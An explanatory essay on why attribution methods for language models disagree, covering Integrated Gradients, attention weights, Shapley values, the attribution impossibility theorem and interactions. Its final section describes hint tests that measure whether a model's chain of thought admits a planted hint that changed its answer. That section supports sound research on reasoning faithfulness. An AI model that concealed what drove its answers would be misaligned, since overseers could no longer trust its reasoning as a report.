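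They justified their method by axioms because they couldn't think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or from the effects of unnatural inputs. One axiom is that inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. Another is that inputs should get the same scores in any two networks that compute the same function, however the networks are built. The straight line is the only single path that satisfies the axiom about interchangeable inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that several other sets of axioms also lead to Integrated Gradients, but that each proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

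Two models can give the same output for every possible input but use the passages differently. One might combine the date from both passages, while the other copies it from the encyclopaedia and uses the railway history only when the encyclopaedia is missing. The axiom about identical functions requires Integrated Gradients to give both models the same scores, so the method cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption when the difference lies entirely inside the network.

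The scores also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for pictures and an embedding of all zeros for text, and recommend checking that the model's output there is close to zero. Someone could also use the embedding of a full stop. If the output is 12 for the real prompt, 2 for the zeros and 5 for the full stops, the scores will add up to 10 with the zero baseline and 7 with the full-stop baseline. With either baseline, the path runs through embeddings that belong to no token, so Integrated Gradients shares the deletion test's problem with inputs unlike anything in training.

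### What an attention weight measures

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, updates the vector at each position in the text by drawing on the vectors at other positions. It does this in units called attention heads, with many heads in each layer. A head computes a query for the position it is updating, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. It then calculates

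weight(i) = softmax( query · key(i) / √d )

output = sum over i of weight(i) × value(i)

where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The weights decide how much of each value the head passes on, and the values are the content.

A large weight on a very small value therefore contributes little. If a head gives a weight of 0.90 to a token whose value has length 0.01, and a weight of 0.10 to the token "1890", whose value has length 1, their contributions have lengths of 0.009 and 0.10, so the date contributes about eleven times as much.

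This is common in real models. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token of the text often gets the largest weight in 98% of a model's heads, although it is usually just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats them as approximately zero. If they are, weight on the first token adds almost nothing to the head's output. A head's weights must add up to 1, so that weight also leaves less for the rest of the text, and the head as a whole contributes less.

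But sinks do affect the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the first token's value points partly against the values of meaningful tokens and cancels some of what they contribute. As a result, a head's output is smallest when the sink has a moderate share of the weight rather than all of it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) likewise found small, slightly opposed sink values in open-weight models from three families. An attention heat map would make the first token look like the most important word in the prompt. Deleting it from the map would hide a real effect, though that effect doesn't help identify where the date came from.

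Attention weights are also hard to interpret because each layer mixes information between positions. By the middle of the network, the vector at "opened" may contain the date that an earlier layer copied from "1890", so a later head that gives a large weight to "opened" may be passing on the date.

Attention weights can also be nearly the same when a model follows an instruction and when it doesn't. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it failed. Among the prompts that most strongly encouraged the word, the average weight on the forbidden word inside the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These weights show where information could flow from, but the model can still use that information differently.

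### The 2019 dispute

In three 2019 papers, researchers debated whether attention explains a model's decisions. Most of the networks they studied were LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer then weighted these vectors, and a classifier used the result to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. To measure agreement, they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention's average correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. For posts about hockey or baseball, its correlation with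 gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simpler component that processes each word separately. For film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the LSTM had mixed information from the whole text into each word's vector, so the attention weight at a word's position applied to more than that word.

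"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. It searched for weights as unlike the originals as possible that moved the output by no more than a small margin, 0.01 for text classification, and often found very different ones. In one negative review, the model's attention had fallen mostly on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the output at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Heat maps of the two versions would highlight different words for the same prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few words give strong evidence and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

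Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect. But for their main type of model, in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. They suggest that the evidence was spread out, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic. Such redundancy also makes leave-one-out miss causes.

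They next removed weights one at a time until the prediction changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In ten of the 16 models whose word vectors drew on surrounding text, ranking the weights by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by size for more than half of the documents. In models whose word vectors drew on no other words, size did at least about as well as gradients, which again suggests that mixing is part of the problem.

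Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text and independently of the network that computes them. No trained model had produced the altered weights. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the original one false.

They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases. For news articles the score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, so failing to find meaning in those attention weights is weak evidence about attention in general. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same model from different random starting points and found that, for diabetes, attention could vary a good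 deal by chance, which made Jain and Wallace's altered weights look less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights could not move as far from the originals as when Jain and Wallace altered them by hand. To test whether the new weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter supplied them to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. On film reviews the scores were 0.905, 0.700 and 0.863, so the alternative weights did worse than equal weights. On a second medical task, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

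Trained attention does contain information about which words matter for a task, but Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that this isn't enough to make it the one faithful account of a prediction. Their simple network shows that certain words are useful evidence, but not that the original model relied on them for a particular text, which is what someone asking about the Forth Bridge wants to know.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Today's language models have many attention heads in each of many layers, so the numbers from those classifiers don't apply to them. Mixing is still a problem in these models, and probably a worse one, because every layer mixes the text again.

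### Calibrating attention against deletions

The simplest way to use so many heads is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that this gave good attributions for some language models and very poor ones for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* replaces the average with a weighted sum:

score(source) = sum over all heads of θ(head) × attention(head, source)

Here θ(head) is a coefficient that sets how much the method relies on that head. The method, AT2, learns these coefficients from deletion tests. In the main experiments, AT2 used 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each, which took about 64,000 passes through the model. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single pass.

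The heads differ widely. In one example, a model read a report of an American football game and stated the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

AT2 beat both averaged attention and gradients at predicting the effects of deletions. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which fits a new surrogate to each answer using many deletions. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the specific task. AT2 can also attribute a final answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages AT2 ranked highest and asking again improved the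 answers.

These results show that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of deletion. But AT2's coefficients come from deletions, so it isn't an independent check on deletion. Even a perfectly trained AT2 would give a low score to a passage that the model used but didn't need.

Training data can limit the method in other ways. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar approach to find which regions of an image a model relied on at each stage of its reasoning. It describes each region by one average attention weight per head, or 1,152 weights for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. It learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so its scores may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

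### Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights leave out the content that a head passes on, and a gradient can show whether that content favoured the answer. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, multiply the two in a method called Grad-ELLM. For token i in one layer, the score is

H(i) = max( 0, weight(i) × sum over c of [ g(c) × value(i, c) ] )

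where c runs over the numbers in the value vector, and g(c) is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the matching number in the attention output. (A token's logit is the raw score that the model gives it before converting all the scores into probabilities.) A token scores highly if it has a large weight and its value pushes the model towards the word it chose. A token that pushes the other way gets zero, the same as an irrelevant one. In practice Huang and Chan use a gentler version of the attention weights, because the ordinary ones concentrate on too few tokens.

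They also found a flaw in an existing test of attributions. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives generally high scores keeps more words and looks better for that reason alone. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20 or fewer. The random scores preserved the model's output better than every method except Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

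When Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that each method kept the same expected share of words, no method was clearly best at choosing which words to keep. Most beat random scores only when more than half of the words stayed. Grad-ELLM had the best average at choosing which words to remove, for both a Llama and a Mistral model. For one model its lead was small, 0.520 against 0.517 for the runner-up. For the other it scored 0.919 against 0.887, but that lead came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, plain attention from the last layer had a higher average than Grad-ELLM, 0.567 against 0.550.

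Huang and Chan describe a second version of the test that is directly relevant to preemption. Normally the network recomputes its attention after the tester removes some words, so it can use other sources. The second version keeps the attention weights from the original run, which resembles Halpern's remedy of holding some facts at their actual values. If the model originally gave most of its attention to the encyclopaedia, it can't shift that attention to the railway history when the tester removes the encyclopaedia's content.

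### When the model's own words are inputs

A classifier makes one prediction, but a language model makes a new one for every token it writes, and each token then becomes an input to the next prediction. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score therefore has no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices:

- the score to explain, such as a token's logit, its probability or its log-probability
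- what to hold fixed, so that it stays in the input but receives no credit
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole sentence
- the process by which the model generates text, for instance from left to right
- the features that can receive credit, such as the prompt alone or the prompt and the model's earlier words

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. Most of the credit goes to "black" if the French words are held fixed and only the prompt can receive it. Both results are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that the English sentence hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

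An attribution map can mislead someone repairing a system. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the map assigns most of the credit to the words just before it. An engineer may conclude that the source document had no effect and adjust how the model generates text. A map restricted to the source document might have highlighted a sentence that the model misread.

Nguyen measured the size of the effect by applying Integrated Gradients to 120 short factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question only 25%, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, so attention sinks can distort gradient-based scores as well. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and the shares could be quite different for long ones.

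Holding the model's earlier words fixed also changed the ranking within the prompt. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. Rankings based on a token's logit, probability and log-probability also differed, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. If a passage raises the logits of all dates equally, it raises the logit of "1890" without making 1890 more likely relative to 1882. Two researchers could therefore use the same model, prompt and method and publish different lists of important words without either making an error.

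### Where completeness fails

Nguyen's main model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can suddenly switch experts. If the output jumps by 3 when that happens, the gradients on either side don't reflect the jump, so the scores omit those 3 units.

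Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. More steps should shrink the gap. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell steadily, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The same program gave almost exact results on a simple linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely. But keeping the same experts also changes what the scores explain, because the baseline now passes through experts chosen for the real input.

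The scores failed completeness but were still useful. In deletion tests, they ranked tokens better than random orderings did for 91% of the words explained, and in tests that added tokens back one by one, they did so for 78%. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed. Satisfying completeness doesn't guarantee useful scores, since other researchers have proved that complete methods can do no better than guessing on some tasks.

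### Following influence through the generated text

An attribution method that holds the model's earlier words fixed measures only the prompt's direct effect on the answer and misses any effect that passes through the chain of thought. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE.

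CAGE starts from any method that scores the inputs to a single prediction, such as deletion or Integrated Gradients. It applies that method to each sentence the model wrote, scoring both the prompt and the model's earlier sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. The total influence of prompt part p on generated sentence t is then

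total(p → t) = direct(p → t) + sum over earlier generated sentences s of [ total(p → s) × direct(s → t) ]

Suppose the model writes a reasoning sentence that depends 0.9 on the encyclopaedia and 0.1 on the question. Its final answer depends 0.7 on that reasoning, 0.1 directly on the encyclopaedia and 0.2 directly on the question. If we count only direct influence, the question matters twice as much as the encyclopaedia. CAGE also counts influence through the reasoning, so it gives the encyclopaedia 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the question 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

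Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with extra sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." They measured the share of original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an even split of the credit. Across five scoring methods and four models, CAGE beat the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest improvement, 134%, raised the share from 0.196 to 0.458, so over half of the original sentences still fell outside the range. This measure also assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally. If the model took a shortcut, an accurate attribution would score lower.

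Deletion tests avoid that assumption. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in every comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets, although some differences were tiny. This is good evidence that counting indirect influence improves predictions of the effects of deletion when a model reasons in several steps.

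CAGE multiplies influences along a chain, which is valid only if influence always passes along it. The example of the boulder and the hiker shows that it doesn't always, so CAGE would credit a passage for the answer even if the passage had changed only the reasoning. CAGE also rescales the prompt's shares in each generated sentence to add up to 1, which assumes that the sentence came entirely from the prompt. If the model remembered 1890 from training and would have given it whatever the prompt contained, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the parts of the prompt.

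## What mathematics shows about why the scores differ

Two passages are enough to make these methods disagree, even if every calculation is exact. Let x₁ be 1 when the encyclopaedia passage is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, and let x₂ do the same for the railway history. Let f be the probability that the model answers 1890. In the redundant case either passage is enough, and

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

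In the joint case the model can work out the date only by combining the two passages. Then

f = x₁x₂

Both formulas give 1 for the real prompt, which contains both passages, and 0 for a prompt with neither. They differ only when the prompt contains just one of the passages, in which case the redundant formula gives 1 and the joint formula gives 0.

Search tools produce both kinds of prompt. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for a single query tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources of a search engine's generated answer, starts from the observation that such sources both repeat and complement each other.

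### Five scores for one passage

Both formulas treat the two passages alike, so it is enough to score the encyclopaedia.

Leave-one-out takes the output with both passages and subtracts the output without the encyclopaedia. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the redundant case and 1 − 0 = 1 in the joint case.

The plain gradient is the slope of f as x₁ changes, which is 1 − x₂ in the redundant case and x₂ in the joint case. Since x₂ is 1, the slopes are 0 and 1. They match the leave-one-out scores only because, in both cases, f is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed.

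Keeping only the encyclopaedia and comparing the result with an empty prompt gives 1 − 0 = 1 in the redundant case and 0 − 0 = 0 in the joint case.

The Shapley value averages a passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. If the passages are redundant, the encyclopaedia adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If the model needs both passages, these numbers are reversed, so the encyclopaedia's Shapley value is one half in either case.

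Integrated Gradients, with an empty prompt as the baseline, raises both switches together from 0 to 1. When both stand at t, the slope is 1 − t in the redundant case and t in the joint case, so the scores are

∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = ½  and  ∫₀¹ t dt = ½

| Method | Redundant | Joint | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | Did the answer need this passage, given the other one? |
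| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | Would weakening this passage slightly change the output? |
| Keeping one alone | 1 | 0 | Would this passage have been enough by itself? |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | How much does this passage add, averaged over both orders? |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | ½ | ½ | How much of the output's rise came through this passage as both faded in together? |

Every number in the table is correct, although someone who reads them all as "how much the passage mattered" will see a contradiction.

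With two passages, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out score and the score for keeping one passage alone. It is therefore one half both for the model where those scores are 0 and 1 and for the model where they are 1 and 0. In a third model, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, each passage separately adds one half to the probability, and all five methods also give each passage one half. A tester can tell the three models apart by reporting the leave-one-out and keep-one-alone scores side by side, which takes only four runs for two passages.

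Changing the baseline also changes what a score measures. If the path for Integrated Gradients starts from a prompt that already contains the railway history, the slope for the encyclopaedia is 0 along the whole path in the redundant case and 1 in the joint case. Its score, previously one half in both cases, becomes 0 and 1 respectively. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same effect in trained networks. In one of their simulations, the outcome was a sum of several terms, one of which was an input that averaged 2. That input's contribution averaged about 2 with a baseline of zero, but centred on zero when the baseline was the input's own average. The choice of baseline could therefore make an input look important or irrelevant for the same example. Koenen and Wright argue that methods disagree mainly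 because they measure different effects, and much less because some methods are better than others.

Scores can measure different things even when they are computed with the same averaging rule. MaxShapley has a language model rate how well each source supports each key point of an answer, then computes exact Shapley values from those ratings. The scores therefore measure support for the answer rather than influence on it. If the encyclopaedia and the railway history support "1890" equally well, they get equal credit, even if the model that wrote the answer took the date from memory.

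### Models with the same outputs and different sources

Now take a model that reads only the first passage it finds, and looks for the encyclopaedia before the railway history. Its output is

x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which is the formula for the redundant case. A model with the opposite preference, for the railway history, has the output x₂ + (1 − x₂)x₁, which multiplies out to the same thing. So does a model that combines both passages whenever it has both. On the real prompt, the date comes from the encyclopaedia in one model, from the railway history in another, and from both in the last. This is the difference between preemption and overdetermination, and all five scores are the same for all three models.

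Better estimates would not help, because the formulas agree for every value of x₁ and x₂, including the values between 0 and 1 that Integrated Gradients uses. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted this, so their axiom requires networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not mention how the network is built. Training might settle on either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on which. The axiom is reasonable for describing how outputs depend on inputs, but someone asking which passage the date came from wants to know how the network computed its answer, and the axiom requires attributions to ignore that.

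Sometimes two models agree on all the prompts a tester can write but differ in between. Suppose a model starts to favour the encyclopaedia sooner, and ignores the railway history completely once x₁ reaches one half. Its output is

m + (1 − m)x₂, where m is the smaller of 2x₁ and 1

When each passage is either wholly present or absent, this model gives the same outputs as the others, so its leave-one-out and Shapley scores don't change. Integrated Gradients now gives the encyclopaedia ¾ and the railway history ¼, because the function changed at inputs that correspond to no actual prompt. These scores aren't evidence that the model processes the encyclopaedia first, since a network that combines both passages could also compute this function.

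A tester could also change the date in the encyclopaedia to 1883 and leave the railway history unchanged. A model that always copies from the encyclopaedia would then answer 1883, and one that always copies from the railway history would answer 1890, so this test separates two models that deletion could not. But a third model might combine the passages when they agree and copy from the encyclopaedia when they conflict. It would also answer 1883, and would match the first model on every prompt of this kind. If two models give the same output for every possible input, no experiment on inputs and outputs can show which is running.

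Only evidence about the model's internals could, and one way to get it is activation patching, which Mueller describes. The experimenter runs the model on a slightly different prompt, records the activation of one component, inserts it into a run on the original prompt, and measures how the output changes. For the Forth Bridge, the encyclopaedia passage in the other prompt might give 1883, and the component might be an attention head that moves dates from that passage to the answer. If inserting the head's activation changes the answer to 1883, the answer depends on the information this head carries.

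If the answer stays at 1890, however, a second head may be carrying the date from the railway history, which would be the same redundancy problem inside the network. Mueller thinks backup components are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because an experimenter can switch off a component already known to matter and see which others begin to affect the output. Simultaneous causes offer no such starting point, so finding them may require a search over sets of components, and a large network has too many sets to test them all. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as switching off active ones. He also suggests building small models with known redundancy to check whether a method finds it.

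### The impossibility theorem

In the two-passage example, some methods give the same scores to models that behave differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail in this way.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. With several baseline inputs, completeness compares the model's output with its average output over those baselines. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method scores each input using only that input's function.

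Suppose someone sees only the scores and wants to know whether the output would rise or fall if one input rose slightly. They can use any rule they like to decide, including one with an element of chance. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models whose output would rise
- specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models whose output would fall

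Someone who ignores the scores and says "rise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method, every rule satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the scores is better than guessing.

An example with one input x, whose real value is 1 and baseline is 0, shows why. In model A, the output equals x. In model B, the output starts at 0, rises at a rate of 3 until it reaches 1.5 at x = ½, and then falls at a rate of 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 as x does, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But if x rises a little further, A's output rises and B's falls. A rule that predicts a rise with probability p when the score is 1 is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity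 at most 1 − p. If the model also contains separate functions of other inputs, linearity keeps the score for x at 1, so looking at all the scores doesn't help.

The proof needs two assumptions. The class of possible models must include functions that bend as B does, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline inputs must also leave room for the function to bend somewhere outside the neighbourhood in question. An input that can only be on or off leaves no such room, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-passage example.

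Suppose two passages each have a Shapley value of one half, and someone has to decide from these scores whether removing the encyclopaedia passage would change the answer. It would not if either passage alone is enough to produce the answer, but it would if both are needed. Since the scores are the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can have a sensitivity and a specificity that add up to more than 1.

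The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives x a score of 1 in model A and −1 in model B, which answers the question correctly, but only if the neighbourhood is small enough that the slope does not change within it. The gradient can be wrong too about what happens when x rises by a lot or when a whole passage is removed.

The theorem limits what anyone can learn from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

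### How much a worst case matters

In the theorem, sensitivity and specificity are minimums over every model in the class, so one pair like A and B is enough to bring their sum down to 1, even if such pairs are rare. The theorem therefore shows that complete and linear methods can fail, but doesn't establish that they fail for a particular model. The outputs of networks trained on real data may bend less than B's. Someone who knew that a model was nearly additive, or that its output changed steadily between the baseline and the real input, could learn a good deal from its scores.

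Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, and in their experiments common methods often did little better than guessing. These findings suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived functions that nobody would train. The average-case result does not give an error rate for today's language models, because it depends on which cases are averaged.

How useful the scores are also depends on the task. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three tasks: predicting the effect of small changes, finding spurious features (ones that a model relies on but shouldn't), and recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They do not claim that the scores are uninformative for every purpose. Integrated Gradients usually beat random orderings in Nguyen's deletion tests, but this doesn't contradict their results, because those tests measured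 which tokens the output depended on when many were missing. A method can do well at that and still be useless for predicting the effect of a small change.

The theorem matters most to someone who has the scores but knows nothing else about the model. To rely on the scores, they would have to show that the model is not like B, and the obvious way is to run it on nearby inputs. But they can answer the original question directly from those runs, so they no longer need the scores.

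As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then querying the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, which they find can outperform many more complicated methods. Suppose the task is to check whether the output always rises with x over some range, and it doesn't at 5% of the points. Checking 59 random points gives a 95% chance of finding an exception (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). In the Forth Bridge example, running the model once without the encyclopaedia shows whether the answer changes, apart from the randomness in how the model picks its tokens. More queries still can't identify the passage that the model read, because that depends on more than its inputs and outputs.

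Researchers seldom define the task first. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined any objective for an explanation, while 77% proposed a new method. These percentages are approximate because they come from a language model's answers to questions about each paper, which matched the researchers' own answers in 88% of 25 checks. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who reported using 16 different feature-attribution techniques. Just over half chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it.

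Sarpong and Commey say it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the choice is between sets of axioms. That is true when the attribution has no stated purpose. If the task is to predict whether the answer would stay the same without the encyclopaedia, a leave-one-out score of 0 is correct, and reading a Shapley value of one half as a partial "no" is a mistake.

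### Interactions cause the disagreement

The redundant and joint cases have something in common that the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 lacks, which is an interaction: the effect of one passage depends on whether the other is present. For two passages,

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the redundant case and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the joint case. For (x₁ + x₂)/2 it is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0.

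*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) sorts attribution methods by how they treat this term. Keeping only one passage ignores it, the Shapley value gives each passage half of it, and leave-one-out gives each passage all of it. The redundant scores are therefore 1, 1 − ½ = ½ and 1 − 1 = 0, and the joint scores are 0, 0 + ½ = ½ and 0 + 1 = 1, as in the table. *GRANITE* proves that if two such methods represent absent inputs in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. With more than two passages, there are also interactions among three or more at once.

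The other source of disagreement they identify is how a method represents absent inputs. In one of their examples, the output depends on two inputs that tend to rise together. If the method fills in the absent input with values that fit the remaining one, the remaining input gets extra credit for what it indicates about the absent one. Something similar could happen if a tester replaced the railway history with text typical of prompts that contain the encyclopaedia passage, because that text might well give 1890 as the year the bridge opened.

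*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI) had already proved a similar result for three methods used on tabular data. It concluded that these methods are trustworthy only when they agree, meaning when there are no interactions. That seems too strict for the two passages. The leave-one-out score of 0 and the keep-alone score of 1 disagree, but both are correct, and together they show that the passages are redundant.

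Laberge and colleagues reduce disagreement by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the model has few interactions, then explaining each region separately. On six real datasets, this could bring the methods closer together. In the redundant case, one region would contain the prompts with the railway history, where f is always 1 and every method gives the encyclopaedia 0. The other would contain the prompts without it, where f = x₁ and every method gives the encyclopaedia 1. The methods now agree because each score is explicitly conditional on whether the prompt contains the railway history, which was previously left unstated.

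Merging inputs into groups is another way to remove interactions. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad, 2026) considers methods that score groups of features, such as patches of an image, and proves that interactions between groups cause these methods to disagree. It proves that they also cause the frequent conflicts between faithfulness metrics, which researchers use to decide which explanation is better. When the groups don't interact, a single explanation is the best by all of these metrics.

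The two-passage example bears this out. If we merge the passages into one group with a single switch z, so that both are present or both absent, the formula becomes 2z − z² in the redundant case and z² in the joint case. Removing the group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives it 1. Keeping the group alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and with only one group there is only one order for the Shapley value to average over, so both of these give 1 as well. For Integrated Gradients the scores are

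∫₀¹ (2 − 2t) dt = 1  and  ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 1

Merging the passages removes disagreements about how to share an interaction, but the plain gradient still disagrees because it measures a slope, not a total change. At z = 1 the slope is 2 − 2 = 0 in the redundant case and 2 in the joint case. Laberge and Ahmad do not list the plain gradient among the methods they discuss, and Koenen and Wright treat it as a measure of sensitivity, unsuitable for dividing up an output.

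The merged score is also less informative. It is 1 in both cases, so it no longer shows whether one passage would have been enough, and it doesn't show which passage the date came from. Laberge and Ahmad themselves ask, in their conference slides, how to interpret a group's contribution. In a real prompt, the group may also need to be larger. If the user's remark about 1890 could have produced the answer too, it interacts with both passages and belongs in their group. In the extreme case, the group contains the whole prompt, and the methods agree only that the prompt as a whole made the difference.

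## Planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

When several passages support the same answer, it is hard to tell which one decided it. A hint test avoids this problem by planting a hint for an answer that nothing else in the prompt supports. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change.

### How the test works

Suppose a multiple-choice question about the opening of the Forth Bridge offers 1879, 1882, 1890 and 1901, and the model picks 1890. The tester asks again, this time adding that a professor of engineering believes the answer is 1882. If the model stays with 1890 or moves to 1879 or 1901, the tester sets the response aside. If it switches to 1882, a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it credits the professor. Then

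acknowledgment rate = switched answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

Comparing the runs with and without the hint is a deletion test that shows whether the hint changed the answer. Reading the chain of thought shows only whether the model mentioned the hint. A model can answer 1882 because of the professor but cite only Victorian engineering, or it can discuss the professor and still answer 1890. The acknowledgment rate excludes the second kind of response because the hint didn't change the answer.

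Some answers would have switched without the hint. Models usually pick tokens at random, and any extra sentence in a prompt can change a close decision. The other wrong options give a rough estimate of how often this happens. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers switch from 1890 to 1882, while 20 switch to 1879 and 20 to 1901. Nobody recommended 1879 or 1901, so chance probably accounts for about 20 of the switches to 1882 too, and the hint caused the other 280 or so. If the reasoning cites the professor in 140 responses, the acknowledgment rate is about 50% (140 of 280) rather than 47% (140 of 300). This estimate assumes that chance spreads switches evenly over the wrong options, which is false if 1882 was already the model's second choice. A better control would be to ask the question many times without the hint and count how often the model answers 1882.

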